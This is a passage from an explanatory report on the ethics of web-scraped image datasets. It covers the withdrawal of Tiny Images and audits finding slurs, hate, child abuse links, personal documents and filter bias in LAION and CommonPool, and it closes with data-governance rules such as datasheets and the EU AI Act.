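The researchers then asked whether the remaining words described anything visible in a photograph. No one can tell from a photograph whether a person is a philanthropist. A search for such a word returns the most distinctive images, so a search for "Bahamian" tends to find people in traditional costume, and a model trained on the results learns the stereotype. Crowd workers rated how easily each word called up a mental image, from 1 (very hard) to 5 (very easy). "Rock star" averaged 4.86, "bookworm" 3.77 and "hobbyist"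 1.20. The researchers recommended against training models on categories that scored below 4.

| Stage | Categories of people | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Before the review | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |
| Without offensive or sensitive categories | 1,239 | 577,244 |
| Without categories that are hard to picture | 158 | 133,697 |

The rating was a rough guide. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, although nothing in a photograph shows that a woman is someone's daughter. Workers gave low scores to words they did not know, such as "cotter", which means a Scottish peasant. The pictures in the surviving categories are also skewed. Those under "mother" mostly show women holding children, because search engines rarely return a picture of a mother on her own. The researchers also warned that "safe" means only that a category's name is inoffensive, and does not make it right to guess from a photograph whether someone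 belongs there.

This repair disrupted little research. The competition version of ImageNet, which most researchers use, has only three categories of people (scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player), so removing 600,000 pictures from the rest of ImageNet did not change the standard test. For the same reason, it did not remove the pictures that the auditors found in the competition version.

Tiny Images could have borne a similar cut, which would have cost it only about 2% of its pictures.

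### What blurring faces costs

ImageNet's makers also looked for a way to protect people who appear in pictures of other things. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, ran face-detection software over the competition version and had crowd workers correct its mistakes. They found 562,626 faces in 243,198 pictures, or 17% of the total, whereas the auditors' software had found people in only 6.3%.

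They then trained 15 network designs three times each on the original pictures, on pictures with the faces blurred, and on pictures with a grey patch over each face. They tested each network on pictures treated the same way as its training pictures. The table shows the average accuracy.

| Pictures | Correct on the first guess | Correct within five guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.0% | 89.1% |
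| Faces blurred | 69.4% | 88.6% |
| Faces covered | 69.1% | 88.4% |

Blurring the faces in ImageNet lowered accuracy by less than a point, which is a small loss. It was concentrated in objects that people wear or hold near their faces. Accuracy within five guesses fell by 8.9 points for harmonicas, 8.7 for masks and 6.0 for snorkels. Networks trained on blurred pictures were also as good a starting point for other tasks. A ResNet-18 trained first on ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10 reached 96.1% on CIFAR-10 whether or not the ImageNet faces were blurred.

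Blurring protects people less than these figures might suggest. Yang and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee privacy, because clothes, height or surroundings can still identify a person. It would have protected people even less in Tiny Images, where the greater risk to privacy was the stored web address of each full-size original. The makers could have deleted those addresses without changing the pictures.

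### Do people stop using a withdrawn dataset?

The main count comes from *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021), which followed three datasets of faces and people through nearly 1,000 research papers. MS-Celeb-1M was Microsoft's collection of celebrities' faces, which also included private individuals. DukeMTMC was surveillance video of people on the Duke University campus. Both went offline in 2019 after an investigation into how their makers had collected them. The third, Labeled Faces in the Wild, was never withdrawn. The study included it because it was widely cited and had a long history.

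The researchers read about a fifth of the papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M, DukeMTMC or their derivatives, and about a twentieth of those for Labeled Faces in the Wild. Among papers published in 2020, after the withdrawals, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M and 73 of DukeMTMC. If the papers they didn't read were similar, the totals for that year would be about 270 and 370. In an earlier blog post, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan had counted at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its removal, many of them at leading conferences.

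Most of this use went through derived datasets. Peng and colleagues could no longer find the original DukeMTMC, but two derived datasets still contained its images. Two public archives had the original MS-Celeb-1M, five derived datasets contained its pictures, and 20 pages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, offered models trained on it.

*Data and its (dis)contents*, a survey of the field, considers it nearly impossible for researchers to control a dataset after releasing it openly. People who keep using the data may also face legal risk. Chen, Yoshida and Takada (2023), in *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, treat using a dataset after its withdrawal as a licence violation. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) warns that merely downloading some datasets can create legal liability.

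Peng and colleagues also blame the way the makers withdrew these datasets, because neither website told people to stop using them. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2022) compared six cases in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* and found the same vagueness in most. The table shows four of the six.

| Dataset | Reason its makers gave | Asked people to stop using it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny Images | Offensive labels and pictures | Yes |
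| MS-Celeb-1M | None on its website; Microsoft told a newspaper that the research challenge was over | No |
| DukeMTMC | None on its website; one of its makers apologised in a student newspaper | No |
| MegaFace, a set of faces from Flickr | The project had met its goals, and upkeep was a burden | No |

Tiny Images was the only one of the six datasets whose makers asked people to stop using it and delete their copies. The figures for MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC may therefore be too high for Tiny Images.

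#### Tiny Images after 2020

Nobody seems to have counted how often researchers have used Tiny Images since its withdrawal. Birhane's thesis and *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) suggest otherwise, because both list Tiny Images among the three datasets that Peng and colleagues examined, but the third was Labeled Faces in the Wild. Luccioni and colleagues state that people in industry and universities still widely circulate, use and cite Tiny Images, but they give no number, and their statement also covers two other datasets.

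The research described earlier gives some indirect evidence of whether the withdrawal worked. Researchers in adversarial training soon switched from Tiny Images to generated pictures, but the letter was not the only reason, because the switch also improved accuracy. The cleaned subset used in work on spotting foreign pictures is still available. CIFAR-10.1 and ciFAIR, the two sets made to check CIFAR scores, also consist partly or wholly of pictures from Tiny Images. Few people probably train on the full collection now, but many probably still use parts of it.

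### Why CIFAR stayed online

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are the most widely used of those parts. The creators of Tiny Images could not take them down, because Krizhevsky distributes them from his own page. They could have asked him to remove them, or asked researchers to stop using them, but their letter does not mention datasets made from Tiny Images. Nobody appears to have published a decision to keep CIFAR, so the reasons for keeping it have to be inferred.

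The two reasons in the withdrawal letter apply only weakly to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Together they contain 120,000 pictures, which one person could look through in about 33 hours at one second each, and students had already looked at every one. The labels include no slurs. Withdrawing CIFAR-10 would also have been far more disruptive than withdrawing Tiny Images, because researchers need the same pictures to compare a new method with the thousands of published results.

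The objection about consent does apply, though, most clearly to the 3,000 photographs of people in CIFAR-100. Luccioni and colleagues name both CIFAR sets, along with Tencent ML-Images, as examples of a wider failure. When makers repair or withdraw a dataset, no one has the job of reviewing the datasets that share its source. Dropping the five classes of people from CIFAR-100 would be easy, but scores on the remaining 95 classes would no longer be comparable with earlier ones.

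### The dispute over retraction

The auditors came to think that withdrawal was the wrong response. In 2021 Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe audited LAION-400M, a set of some 400 million captioned web pictures, and reported serious faults. Even so, they wrote that closing a dataset after such an audit is "often a step backwards for the community", because it does little about the underlying problems. Companies had kept datasets of that size to themselves, so an open one gave outsiders a rare chance to study what such collections contain. The auditors preferred a stricter licence that would limit use outside research.

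The auditors never measured how much pornography Tiny Images contained, and anyone who wanted to find out now would need one of the copies that its makers asked people to delete. Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who had criticised ImageNet's categories of people in 2019, raised the same problem about datasets that disappear. Researchers need to be able to examine a dataset if systems in everyday use learned from it.

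The proposed licence is less convincing. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub pages with models trained on MS-Celeb-1M, whose licence allowed only non-commercial research. The models on three pages carried the same restriction, while those on the other 18 had licences that permit commercial use. Peng and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that a licence has little effect once other people have copies of the data or models trained on it.

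Luccioni and colleagues argue against continued distribution because the people in the pictures did not consent, and a label such as "rape suspect" attached to a stranger's photograph may be defamatory. Every further copy repeats that harm, and a conference that accepts papers based on a withdrawn dataset implicitly approves of its use. Luccioni and colleagues also point out that unrepaired copies of ImageNet still circulate. This weakens the case for repair, since old copies stay in use after a repair, just as they do after a withdrawal.

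Both sides want researchers to be able to study a dataset like Tiny Images, and neither wants it to be free for anyone to download. Luccioni and colleagues propose that makers set a withdrawn dataset aside and publish rules for who may see it, since it can still serve as a research object, a historical record or legal evidence. Peng and colleagues recommend that makers decide on requests one at a time when the risk is high, and cite a social science project that already does so. Restricted access would let researchers audit the dataset without making the slurs and photographs public again. Someone would have to manage that access, though, and dataset makers told Peng and colleagues that the work of making datasets was already undervalued.

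Other proposals deal with copies of withdrawn datasets and later papers that use them. Luccioni and colleagues want makers who withdraw a dataset to publish a report with their reasons, a timetable, a way to appeal and a list of affected derived datasets. They also suggest that conferences require authors to confirm that they have not used a withdrawn dataset. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) adds that sites hosting datasets could keep a permanent page for each withdrawn one, with its original description and the reasons for its removal.

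Hosts can also remove datasets after complaints. Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* describes how a dental journal learned from a critic that a dataset on Kaggle, a data-sharing site, contained its images. The journal complained of copyright infringement, and Kaggle removed the dataset. This works only where a host controls the copy and someone has a claim to make.

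By these standards, the makers of Tiny Images did well at explaining their reasons and giving instructions. But they gave no timetable or way to appeal, and they did not say what should happen to derived datasets. They also could not write to the people who had copies, because anyone could download the dataset and nobody had kept a full record of who did. Their letter offered auditors no way to request access.

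## Have larger web-scraped datasets repeated the problems?

Most larger web-scraped datasets have repeated the problems. The public image datasets that followed Tiny Images are 5 to 160 times as large, and auditors have found slurs, pornography, identity documents and unblurred faces in them. In LAION-5B they also found links to images of child sexual abuse. Nobody can look through billions of pictures, so the makers filter them with software. Filtering makes models trained on the data better at recognising things, but it misses a good deal of harmful material and discards pictures of some groups of people more often than those of others.

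### Links in place of pictures

LAION, a German non-profit organisation, released LAION-400M in 2021 and LAION-5B in 2022. In *DataComp* (2023), Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues introduced CommonPool, an even larger pool from which researchers can pick training sets, and DataComp-1B, their own best selection from it. All four datasets come from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web.

| Dataset | Released | Entries | Size compared with Tiny Images |
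|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 414 million | 5 times |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | 5.8 billion | 73 times |
| CommonPool | 2023 | 12.8 billion | 161 times |
| DataComp-1B | 2023 | 1.4 billion | 18 times |

Tiny Images stored the pictures themselves, but these datasets list only each picture's web address and a caption. Anyone who wants the pictures runs a program that fetches them from the original websites.

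CommonPool lists links to pictures, so a picture drops out of later downloads when its website deletes it. In April 2025, Hong, Hutson and colleagues tried to download 12.8 million CommonPool pictures for *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), and 21.4% of the links failed. Deletion doesn't affect copies already downloaded, and the captions stay in the list.

A dataset's makers can also say that they are not responsible for removing pictures. When someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, one of its makers replied that the website hosting them was responsible, because LAION was "not hosting any of these images".

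### How the caption filter works

Each caption is the picture's alt text, which website owners write for people who cannot see the picture. Unlike a search word, it is written for one particular picture. But many owners write it to attract search engines, or write nothing useful. Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, cite a survey of the million most popular websites, in which 10.9% of the home-page pictures with alt text had text such as "blank".

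Gadre and colleagues built CommonPool in five steps:

1. They collected picture addresses and alt text from web pages archived between 2014 and 2022 and removed repeats, which left about 88 billion pairs.
2. They tried to download about 40 billion of the pictures and got 16.8 billion.
3. One program scored the captions for obscene, sexual or threatening language, and another scored the pictures for explicit content. Together they removed about 19% of the pairs.
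4. A third program removed pictures that nearly matched those in standard test sets. From the remaining 13.1 billion pairs, the makers drew 12.8 billion at random.
5. A face detector recorded where the faces were, so that the download program could blur them.

The most important filter comes after this, and it uses CLIP. CLIP consists of two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Its training rewards them for producing similar lists of numbers for a picture and its own caption, and dissimilar lists for a picture and somebody else's caption. If u is the picture's list and v the caption's, the pair's score is

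score = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the bottom multiplies their lengths. If a picture's list is (2, 1, 2), a caption with the list (1, 2, 2) scores (2 + 2 + 4) / (3 × 3) = 0.89, and one with the list (−2, 2, 1) scores (−4 + 2 + 2) / 9 = 0. The Tiny Images program compared pixels with almost the same calculation.

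Real lists have hundreds of entries, and real scores are much lower. LAION kept pairs that scored at least 0.3 for LAION-400M and at least 0.28 for LAION-2B-en, the 2.3-billion-pair English part of LAION-5B. The standard DataComp version of the filter keeps the best-scoring 30% of the pool, which meant a threshold of 0.243 with one version of CLIP.

The score measures only whether the caption fits the picture. A pornographic picture with an accurate caption can score well, and so can a photograph of a stranger captioned with a slur, if CLIP has learned to associate the slur with such people. The score doesn't account for who owns the picture or whether the people in it agreed to its use.

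OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures that it never released, so outsiders cannot check which connections CLIP learned, or from what. OpenAI's documentation listed any use of CLIP in a deployed product as out of scope, yet companies have built image generators on data filtered with CLIP.

### The first audit of LAION-400M

In *Multimodal datasets*, Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe first tried LAION's own search page. Harmless queries, including words for female relatives, returned pornographic pictures, some showing sexual violence. The researchers acknowledged that the search program might have caused some of these results, so they also counted words in the dataset itself.

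They searched the captions for three ordinary words, two for ethnic groups and one for a religious role, and found 89,051 matches. In 25,201 of these entries (28%), the caption or the web address also contained a term from a short list of sexual words. LAION had tagged only 5% of the 25,201 as unsafe and 59% as unlikely to be unsafe.

The word list was crude because it included words such as "hot" and "adult", which also appear in harmless phrases like "adult-sized costume". If the program also matched parts of words, "hot" would have flagged every web address containing "photo". The 28% is probably too high, and some of LAION's tags were presumably right. But LAION had estimated that pornographic material made up less than 1% of the whole dataset, and it seems unlikely that harmless matches explain the whole difference.

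The auditors also found harmless pictures with offensive captions. The same fault led to the withdrawal of Tiny Images, but it is harder to repair in LAION-400M, which has 414 million captions rather than a list of nouns that one person could read.

### Does a larger dataset contain more hate?

Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023), in *Into the LAION's Den*, compared the captions of LAION-400M and LAION-2B-en. They ran a sample from each through pysentimiento, a program that scores text from 0 to 1 separately for hateful, targeted and aggressive language. Their measure, the Hate Content Rate, is the percentage of captions with at least one score above 0.5.

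| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
|---|---|---|
| Captions sampled | 3.2 million | 12.8 million |
| Hate Content Rate | 0.298% | 0.344% |
| Margin of error (95%) | 0.292 to 0.304% | 0.341 to 0.347% |
| Implied total in the dataset | about 1.2 million | about 8 million |

According to the abstract, hateful content rose by nearly 12%. This relative increase is a cautious estimate because it compares the top of the first range with the bottom of the second. Comparing the two rates directly gives a relative increase of 15%. In absolute terms, the larger dataset had about five more hateful captions in every 10,000.

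The difference is too large to be chance, but size may not be the cause. LAION had lowered the CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28 between the two datasets, and the researchers suspect that LAION also drew more on poorer parts of Common Crawl. Both changes make a dataset bigger, so in practice quality may well fall as size grows, but the comparison cannot show that it must.

The program also classifies a broad range of text as hateful. It gave a hatefulness score of 0.902 to a caption that was a political headline claiming government spending would go to illegal immigrants. The rates are therefore better for comparing the two datasets than for estimating how much hate speech either contains.

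The same study tested whether LAION's filter for explicit pictures also removes hateful captions. Dropping every picture the filter flags would lower the rate of hateful captions from 0.34% to 0.24%. The remaining hateful captions, some of which describe sexual violence against women, accompany pictures that look harmless, so a filter that checks only pictures can't catch them.

### Does more data make models more racist?

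*On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023), an early preprint, compared two versions of one large model, one trained on 400 million pairs and the other on LAION's 2 billion. The version trained on 2 billion was 1.5 points more accurate on ImageNet. But when choosing a description for photographs of Black men, it gave "criminal" an average probability of 0.65, while the other version gave it 0.22.

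*The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling* (Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues, 2024) extended the test to 14 models. It used the Chicago Face Database, which contains portraits of 597 people in identical grey T-shirts. They had agreed to take part, were paid, and stated their own race and gender. For every portrait, each model chose the best-fitting of eight descriptions: a human being, an animal, one of three kinds of ape, a thief, a criminal or a suspicious person.

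Three model designs were available in versions trained on each dataset. The table shows how often they chose "criminal".

| Design | Black men, 400 million pairs | Black men, 2 billion pairs | White men, 400 million pairs | White men, 2 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (smaller) | 89% | 49% | 63% | 27% |
| ViT-B/32 (smaller) | 99% | 80% | 89% | 33% |
| ViT-L/14 (larger) | 12% | 77% | 8% | 61% |

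The abstract highlights the bottom row, where the rate for Black men rose by 65 percentage points (given as "65%" in the abstract). In the two smaller designs, the rate fell by 40 and 20 points, so more data did not consistently make models more likely to classify people as criminals.

Even the rise in the larger model is less clear than it looks. A chart in the paper shows how the average probability of each description changed. For Black men, "criminal" gained 63 points, "suspicious person" lost 65 and "human being" gained 1, so the change was mostly from one insult to another. The larger model got worse for White women on this measure, with "human being" losing 56 points. In the smaller models, "human being" gained in every group.

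In all six comparisons, the models labeled Black men as criminals more often than White men. The gap grew with the larger dataset in two of the three model designs, from 10 to 46 points in ViT-B/32 and from 4 to 16 in ViT-L/14.

The researchers warn that changing the descriptions, their wording or the model could easily reverse the results. The test is also artificial, since "human being" was the only neutral description available and few people would caption a portrait that way. A model offered "a man in a grey T-shirt" might have chosen it. But the wording doesn't explain why the same list produced more insults for one group than for another when clothing, lighting and expression were held constant.

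### Illegal images in LAION-5B

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory announced that LAION-5B contained child sexual abuse material. Its announcement, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, reported hundreds of known images. The full report, Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023), counted 3,226 suspected cases, or about one in every 1.8 million entries. Outside checkers confirmed 1,008 of the suspected cases.

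Thiel worked partly with hashes, short codes computed from pictures, which investigators can compare with the codes of images already known to be illegal. Nobody has to look at the pictures, but this method cannot identify an image that nobody has reported before, so the true number may be higher. LAION's classifier for explicit pictures had missed some of the images.

LAION took down both LAION-5B and LAION-400M, citing a "zero tolerance policy for illegal content" in a statement (Fortune, 2023). The Stanford group thought the images, though a tiny share of the dataset, probably helped image generators produce abusive pictures, and that they compounded the harm to victims who appeared repeatedly. Thiel told Fortune that the problem went back to AI projects "effectively rushed to market".

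In August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, without the links to the images that investigators had detected. The makers of Tiny Images had ruled out a repair because nobody could check all the pictures. LAION could attempt one because it only had to delete links from a list, and investigators had already identified the worst of them.

The repair did not change earlier copies of the list or models already trained on it. Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen were trained on parts of LAION's data, according to their developers. LAION had advised against using the dataset for deployed products without careful investigation.

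### Personal documents and faces in CommonPool

Gadre and colleagues warned that CommonPool was "highly likely" to contain sensitive data, and they set the download program to blur faces by default. In a 2025 study, Hong and colleagues checked how much personal information remained in a random sample of 12.8 million entries, 0.1% of the dataset.

They found pictures of credit cards, driving licences, passports, birth certificates and US Social Security numbers. Some of the passports and birth certificates belonged to children. Software flagged the candidates, and people checked them by eye because the software often mistook random strings of digits for account numbers.

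The most careful count is of résumés and cover letters. Researchers searched for related words and found 3,634 pictures that could still be downloaded, of which 805 showed a legible document that was not obviously fake. They then looked for the applicants online and counted a document only if a public profile or news article matched the name and at least three other details. They counted 168, which implies between 136,000 and 200,000 in the whole dataset. Some gave the applicant's disability, race or criminal record, or the birth dates of their children. Twenty of the documents appeared on more than one image-hosting site, so deleting the original would have left copies online.

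The researchers tested the blurring by running a second face detector, Amazon Rekognition, on 100,000 random pictures. It found faces in 1,445 pictures where CommonPool's detector had found none. People checked these and confirmed human faces in 854, which implies that 100 to 119 million pictures in the full dataset have unblurred faces. Most of the missed faces covered less than 400 square pixels, about 20 by 20, and would be hard to identify on their own. Others were large and clear, and some came with a name in the caption or the picture.

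Anyone can also switch off the blurring, and can find the faces using the list of locations that the download program blurs.

The file data that cameras attach to pictures also exposed personal information. About 102,000 pictures in the sample had location tags. In a check of 5,000 of them, 28.6% had exact coordinates, and about 6% of those with exact coordinates also included someone's full name.

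The 142 entries that linked a full name to a person's religion, race or sexual orientation included celebrities and people who had spoken to a newspaper, so not all of this information was private in the ordinary sense. But someone who discusses their sexuality in an interview hasn't agreed to have it included in a training set. People can ask to have an entry removed through a tool on Hugging Face if they know they are in the dataset.

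### Owners who said no

Website owners and photographers can refuse the use of their material in several ways. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025) looked for such refusals in samples of the English entries in CommonPool.

They first searched captions, text inside the pictures and the attached file data for copyright notices. In the larger sample, 1.22 million of 47.7 million downloadable pictures had one, which implies about 122 million in the full dataset. Nine in ten of these notices were in the file data, where a viewer would not see them. A copyright notice is a claim of ownership and not quite a refusal, but anyone who copies a picture with one would find it hard to claim they didn't know it was owned.

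Watermarks are more visible, but software detects them poorly. The researchers examined 955 random pictures by eye and found watermarks on 106, or 11%, so the share in the whole dataset is probably between 9% and 13%. They also tried four detectors on the same pictures. One that had found 96% of the watermarks in a standard test found 52% here, and more than half of the pictures it flagged had none. It often mistook ordinary text for a watermark. Dataset makers cannot yet rely on such tools to exclude watermarked pictures.

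The researchers read the terms of service of the 50 web domains that supplied the most pictures, about 45% of the English sample. About 60% of the pictures from these domains, or about 27% of the whole English sample, came from sites that forbid scraping (automated copying). The 27% figure is uncertain because almost half of the pictures from the 50 domains were on hosting or delivery services, whose terms may differ from those of the website that displayed the picture. CommonPool lists only the picture's address and not the page's, so nobody can look up the right terms.

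#### A refusal by name

Many sites also have a robots.txt file, which lists the crawlers (automated programs) that may visit. Among pictures from sites with a rule for GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, 93% came from sites that blocked it completely. The figure for Common Crawl's crawler was 89%. None came from a site that completely blocked Google's image search, so the owners were evidently refusing AI companies rather than visitors in general.

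These bans have little effect on CommonPool because its download program uses none of the banned names, and few sites ban every program. Of the pictures from sites with a general rule for all programs, only 4% came from sites that blocked everything. The program respects a refusal attached to an individual picture, but a site owner would have to add one to each.

Many of the site owners probably refused only after their pages had been archived. Common Crawl respects robots.txt, and it archived the pages between 2014 and 2022, before most owners had thought about AI training. But each new user of CommonPool downloads the pictures again, and the list still links to sites whose owners have since refused. By July 2025, people had downloaded CommonPool more than 2 million times. Only a block on the site's own server reliably stops the pictures from being downloaded. In the sample that Hong, Hutson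 and colleagues downloaded, servers blocked access to about 4% of the pictures.

### What filtering gains, and whom it removes

Filtering improves accuracy. Gadre and colleagues trained CLIP-style models of the same design, with equal computation, on different selections from CommonPool, then tested them on ImageNet without further training. The model trained on the best selection, DataComp-1B, reached 79.2% accuracy, 6.9 points more than the one trained on the unfiltered pool, which has about nine times as many image-text pairs. OpenAI's original CLIP had reached 75.5%. With equal computation, a model trained on the 2.3 billion pairs of LAION-2B scored 73.1%, only 0.3 points more than one trained on LAION-400M.

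The Tiny Images team had hoped that quantity would make up for bad labels. In these experiments, removing most of the pictures helped more than using five times as many. But the ImageNet competition set has only three classes of people, so its score is almost no guide to how a filter handles pictures of people. Gadre and colleagues tested their models on 37 other tasks, but most of these were also about recognising things.

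The filters remove a lot of explicit material, but not all of it. In their 2024 audit, Hong and colleagues used an internet company's categories to sort the websites behind about 400,000 CommonPool entries. About 1% of the entries came from sites in the category for pornography, extremism and violence, although they had all passed the explicit-content filters. The auditors read these entries' captions and judged 211 sexually explicit. Only 11 of the 211 also passed the CLIP filter, perhaps because captions on such sites rarely describe the picture well.

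Scaling the 11 captions up to the whole dataset gives about 350,000, though with so few examples the true number could be half that or nearly double. Five of the explicit captions used words that suggested young people, and the auditors chose not to look at those pictures. They warn against assuming that CommonPool is free of the material found in LAION-5B.

Researchers applied the CLIP filter to 12.8 million entries to see whose content it removes. It kept 30% of all entries but 48% of those with English captions, because CLIP had learned from English. English captions made up 36% of the pool before filtering and, by these figures, about 57% afterward. The filter also kept a higher share of entries in Spanish, French, German and other Western European languages than in the remaining languages, and a higher share from websites with Western country domains than from others.

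Captions mentioning gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender people passed the filter less often than captions mentioning other groups. Among pictures with a single face, Amazon's software classed 42% more as male than as female before filtering, and 64% more afterwards. Women over 20 passed less often than men of the same age, while girls and young women passed more often than boys and young men. The auditors call this pattern "exclusion amplification", because groups that were already scarce became scarcer.

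The pattern did not hold for race. The filter removed faces classified as Asian most often, then White, then Latino, and Black faces least often. The auditors relied on CLIP itself to guess race from photographs, and they treat the results as showing how CLIP sorts faces, not as a count of real groups.

The researchers also caution that sites run by or for one group may have better alt text, in which case the filter would favour that group's pictures even if CLIP had no bias. Someone training a model on the result would get the same lopsided data whatever the cause.

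Careful captions also explain why pictures from stock photo agencies passed the filter most often, at a rate 20 percentage points above the next category of site. The agencies write precise descriptions because customers search by them. A marketplace where teachers sell worksheets to one another also ranked near the top. The filter therefore favours pictures whose owners make their living by charging for them, and it cannot detect the owners' objections.

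## What do data rules now require, and would they have caught it?

Today's rules would probably not have caught the slurs in Tiny Images. The EU and Californian rules on training data apply to developers who bring AI systems or models to the public, not to academics who give away a dataset. Datasheets, which would have prompted the makers to check their list of nouns, are voluntary. Data-protection law does the most for the people in the pictures, but it probably did not cover an American research project.

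These rules are all forms of data governance, which settles who decides what goes into a dataset, who documents it, who may use it and who can have something removed. For Tiny Images, the makers chose the source of the nouns, and the search results in effect determined the pictures. The makers described the collection in their papers and let anyone download it. The papers mention no way for a person to have a picture removed.

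### Datasheets and audit cards

Electronic components come with a datasheet listing their operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020) proposes the same for datasets, with questions about each one's motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. It recommends that dataset makers read all the questions before collecting anything, while they can still change their plans. It also recommends that people rather than software write the answers, because the main purpose is to make dataset makers think.

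No such form existed in 2008. A datasheet for Tiny Images, filled in with what is now known, would include these answers:

| Question, shortened | Answer for Tiny Images |
|---|---|
| Are there errors, noise or redundancies? | Yes. About 44% of a hand-checked sample matched their noun, and a picture can appear under several nouns. |
| Could any of the data be offensive or insulting? | Yes. The nouns include slurs. |
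| Can anyone identify individuals from it? | Yes. Some nouns are names of real people, and the records give the web address of each original picture. |
| Did an ethics board review the collection? | The makers' papers mention no review. |
| Did the people pictured know, and did they consent? | No. The makers took the pictures from search engines without contacting anyone. |

The makers could have written most of these answers in 2008 without further work, and the 44% was already in their paper. Only the question about offensive content would have required more work, because they would have had to read the nouns. But without reading them, they could still have answered that they knew of no offensive content. Gebru and colleagues accept this limit and write that a datasheet is not meant to verify what a dataset contains.

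Their two worked examples are datasheets for Labeled Faces in the Wild and for a set of film reviews. They chose these datasets largely because the makers had documented them well, so the examples don't show how the form would work for a badly documented dataset. Other researchers have since written datasheets for well-known older datasets. According to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*, these datasheets showed that such information provides warning signs and could have exposed problems sooner.

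A dataset audit card is a one-page summary written by outsiders instead of the dataset's makers. Prabhu and Birhane published one with their survey of ImageNet. A card for Tiny Images could have listed the offensive nouns and the number of pictures under each. It would have been stronger evidence than a datasheet, but nobody is required to write one, and an auditor can do so only after the makers release the dataset and let outsiders see it.

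### Ethics boards, conferences and repositories

Documentation and review are still patchy. *Benchmark Data Repositories* cites a survey of 100 papers that introduced datasets involving people, only 5 of which mentioned review by an ethics board or equivalent body. Some of the other 95 may have had a review without mentioning it. In the same survey, 36.6% of more than 100 papers on new computer vision datasets did not describe the people who labelled the data. In a separate survey of more than 1,800 text datasets, 69% had no licence specified on Hugging Face.

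An ethics board might have asked about the people in Tiny Images, but it probably would not have read all 75,846 nouns used as labels. It might not have reviewed the project at all, since US rules exempt most research on existing data.

A growing number of conferences ask ethics reviewers to look at papers that raise concerns. Under the code of ethics of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, researchers should not use datasets that their makers have withdrawn, except to audit or criticise them. This exception would let someone study a surviving copy of Tiny Images. The rule does not apply to people who do not publish at the conference, including companies that train models on withdrawn datasets without publishing. Hundreds of papers probably used DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M in the year after their withdrawal, so a written rule is useful only if reviewers check for such datasets.

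The sites that host datasets could do more. Some large ones, including Zenodo and Mendeley, see their role as providing storage and do not review data. Papers with Code, a site that linked papers to datasets, warned on its Tiny Images page that the dataset "has been retracted and should not be used". That warning disappeared when the site closed in 2025.

The UC Irvine ML Repository still has its notice about sensitive information in CIFAR-10. The same page lists a CC BY 4.0 licence, which allows any reuse, including commercial use, with credit to the source. The makers of Tiny Images did not ask for or receive such permission from the photographers or the people pictured. A reader who looked only at the licence could reasonably conclude that the pictures were free to use.

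Notices can also stay wrong for years. The repository's documentation for a German set of bank customers' credit records, dating from 1994, mixed up or misdescribed the categories of eight variables. For example, the code it listed for homeowners stood for renters. The researcher Groemping traced the papers behind the data and donated a corrected version in 2019, but the faulty version has been widely used in research.

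### Europe's rules for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets stricter requirements for riskier AI systems. It covers anyone who puts an AI system or general-purpose model on the European market, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. Tiny Images was neither a system nor a model. The act also has exemptions for scientific research.

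Its most detailed rules on data apply to high-risk systems. These include systems for sensitive purposes such as hiring and policing, and systems that are safety components of regulated products. The text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires their developers to manage data properly, including:

- where the data came from and, for personal data, why someone originally collected it
- how people labelled and cleaned it
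- whether it contains biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination
- what is missing, and how to make up for it

The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible, free of errors". The Commission's plain-language summary leaves out "to the best extent possible", which makes the rule look stricter than it is. Article 10 sets no maximum error rate.

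A company that trained a high-risk system on Tiny Images, using the nouns as labels, would struggle to defend labels that were wrong more often than right, and an honest check for bias would reveal the slurs. But the article's standard depends on the intended purpose, so the wrong nouns would hardly matter to a company that used only the pictures, as many researchers did. A company can also meet the standard with a combination of datasets, so it could probably offset a poor one with a clean one.

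The act requires the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information the suppliers will provide, but it exempts suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence. A free dataset with such a licence would probably count as a component, so its makers would have no duty to help the developer.

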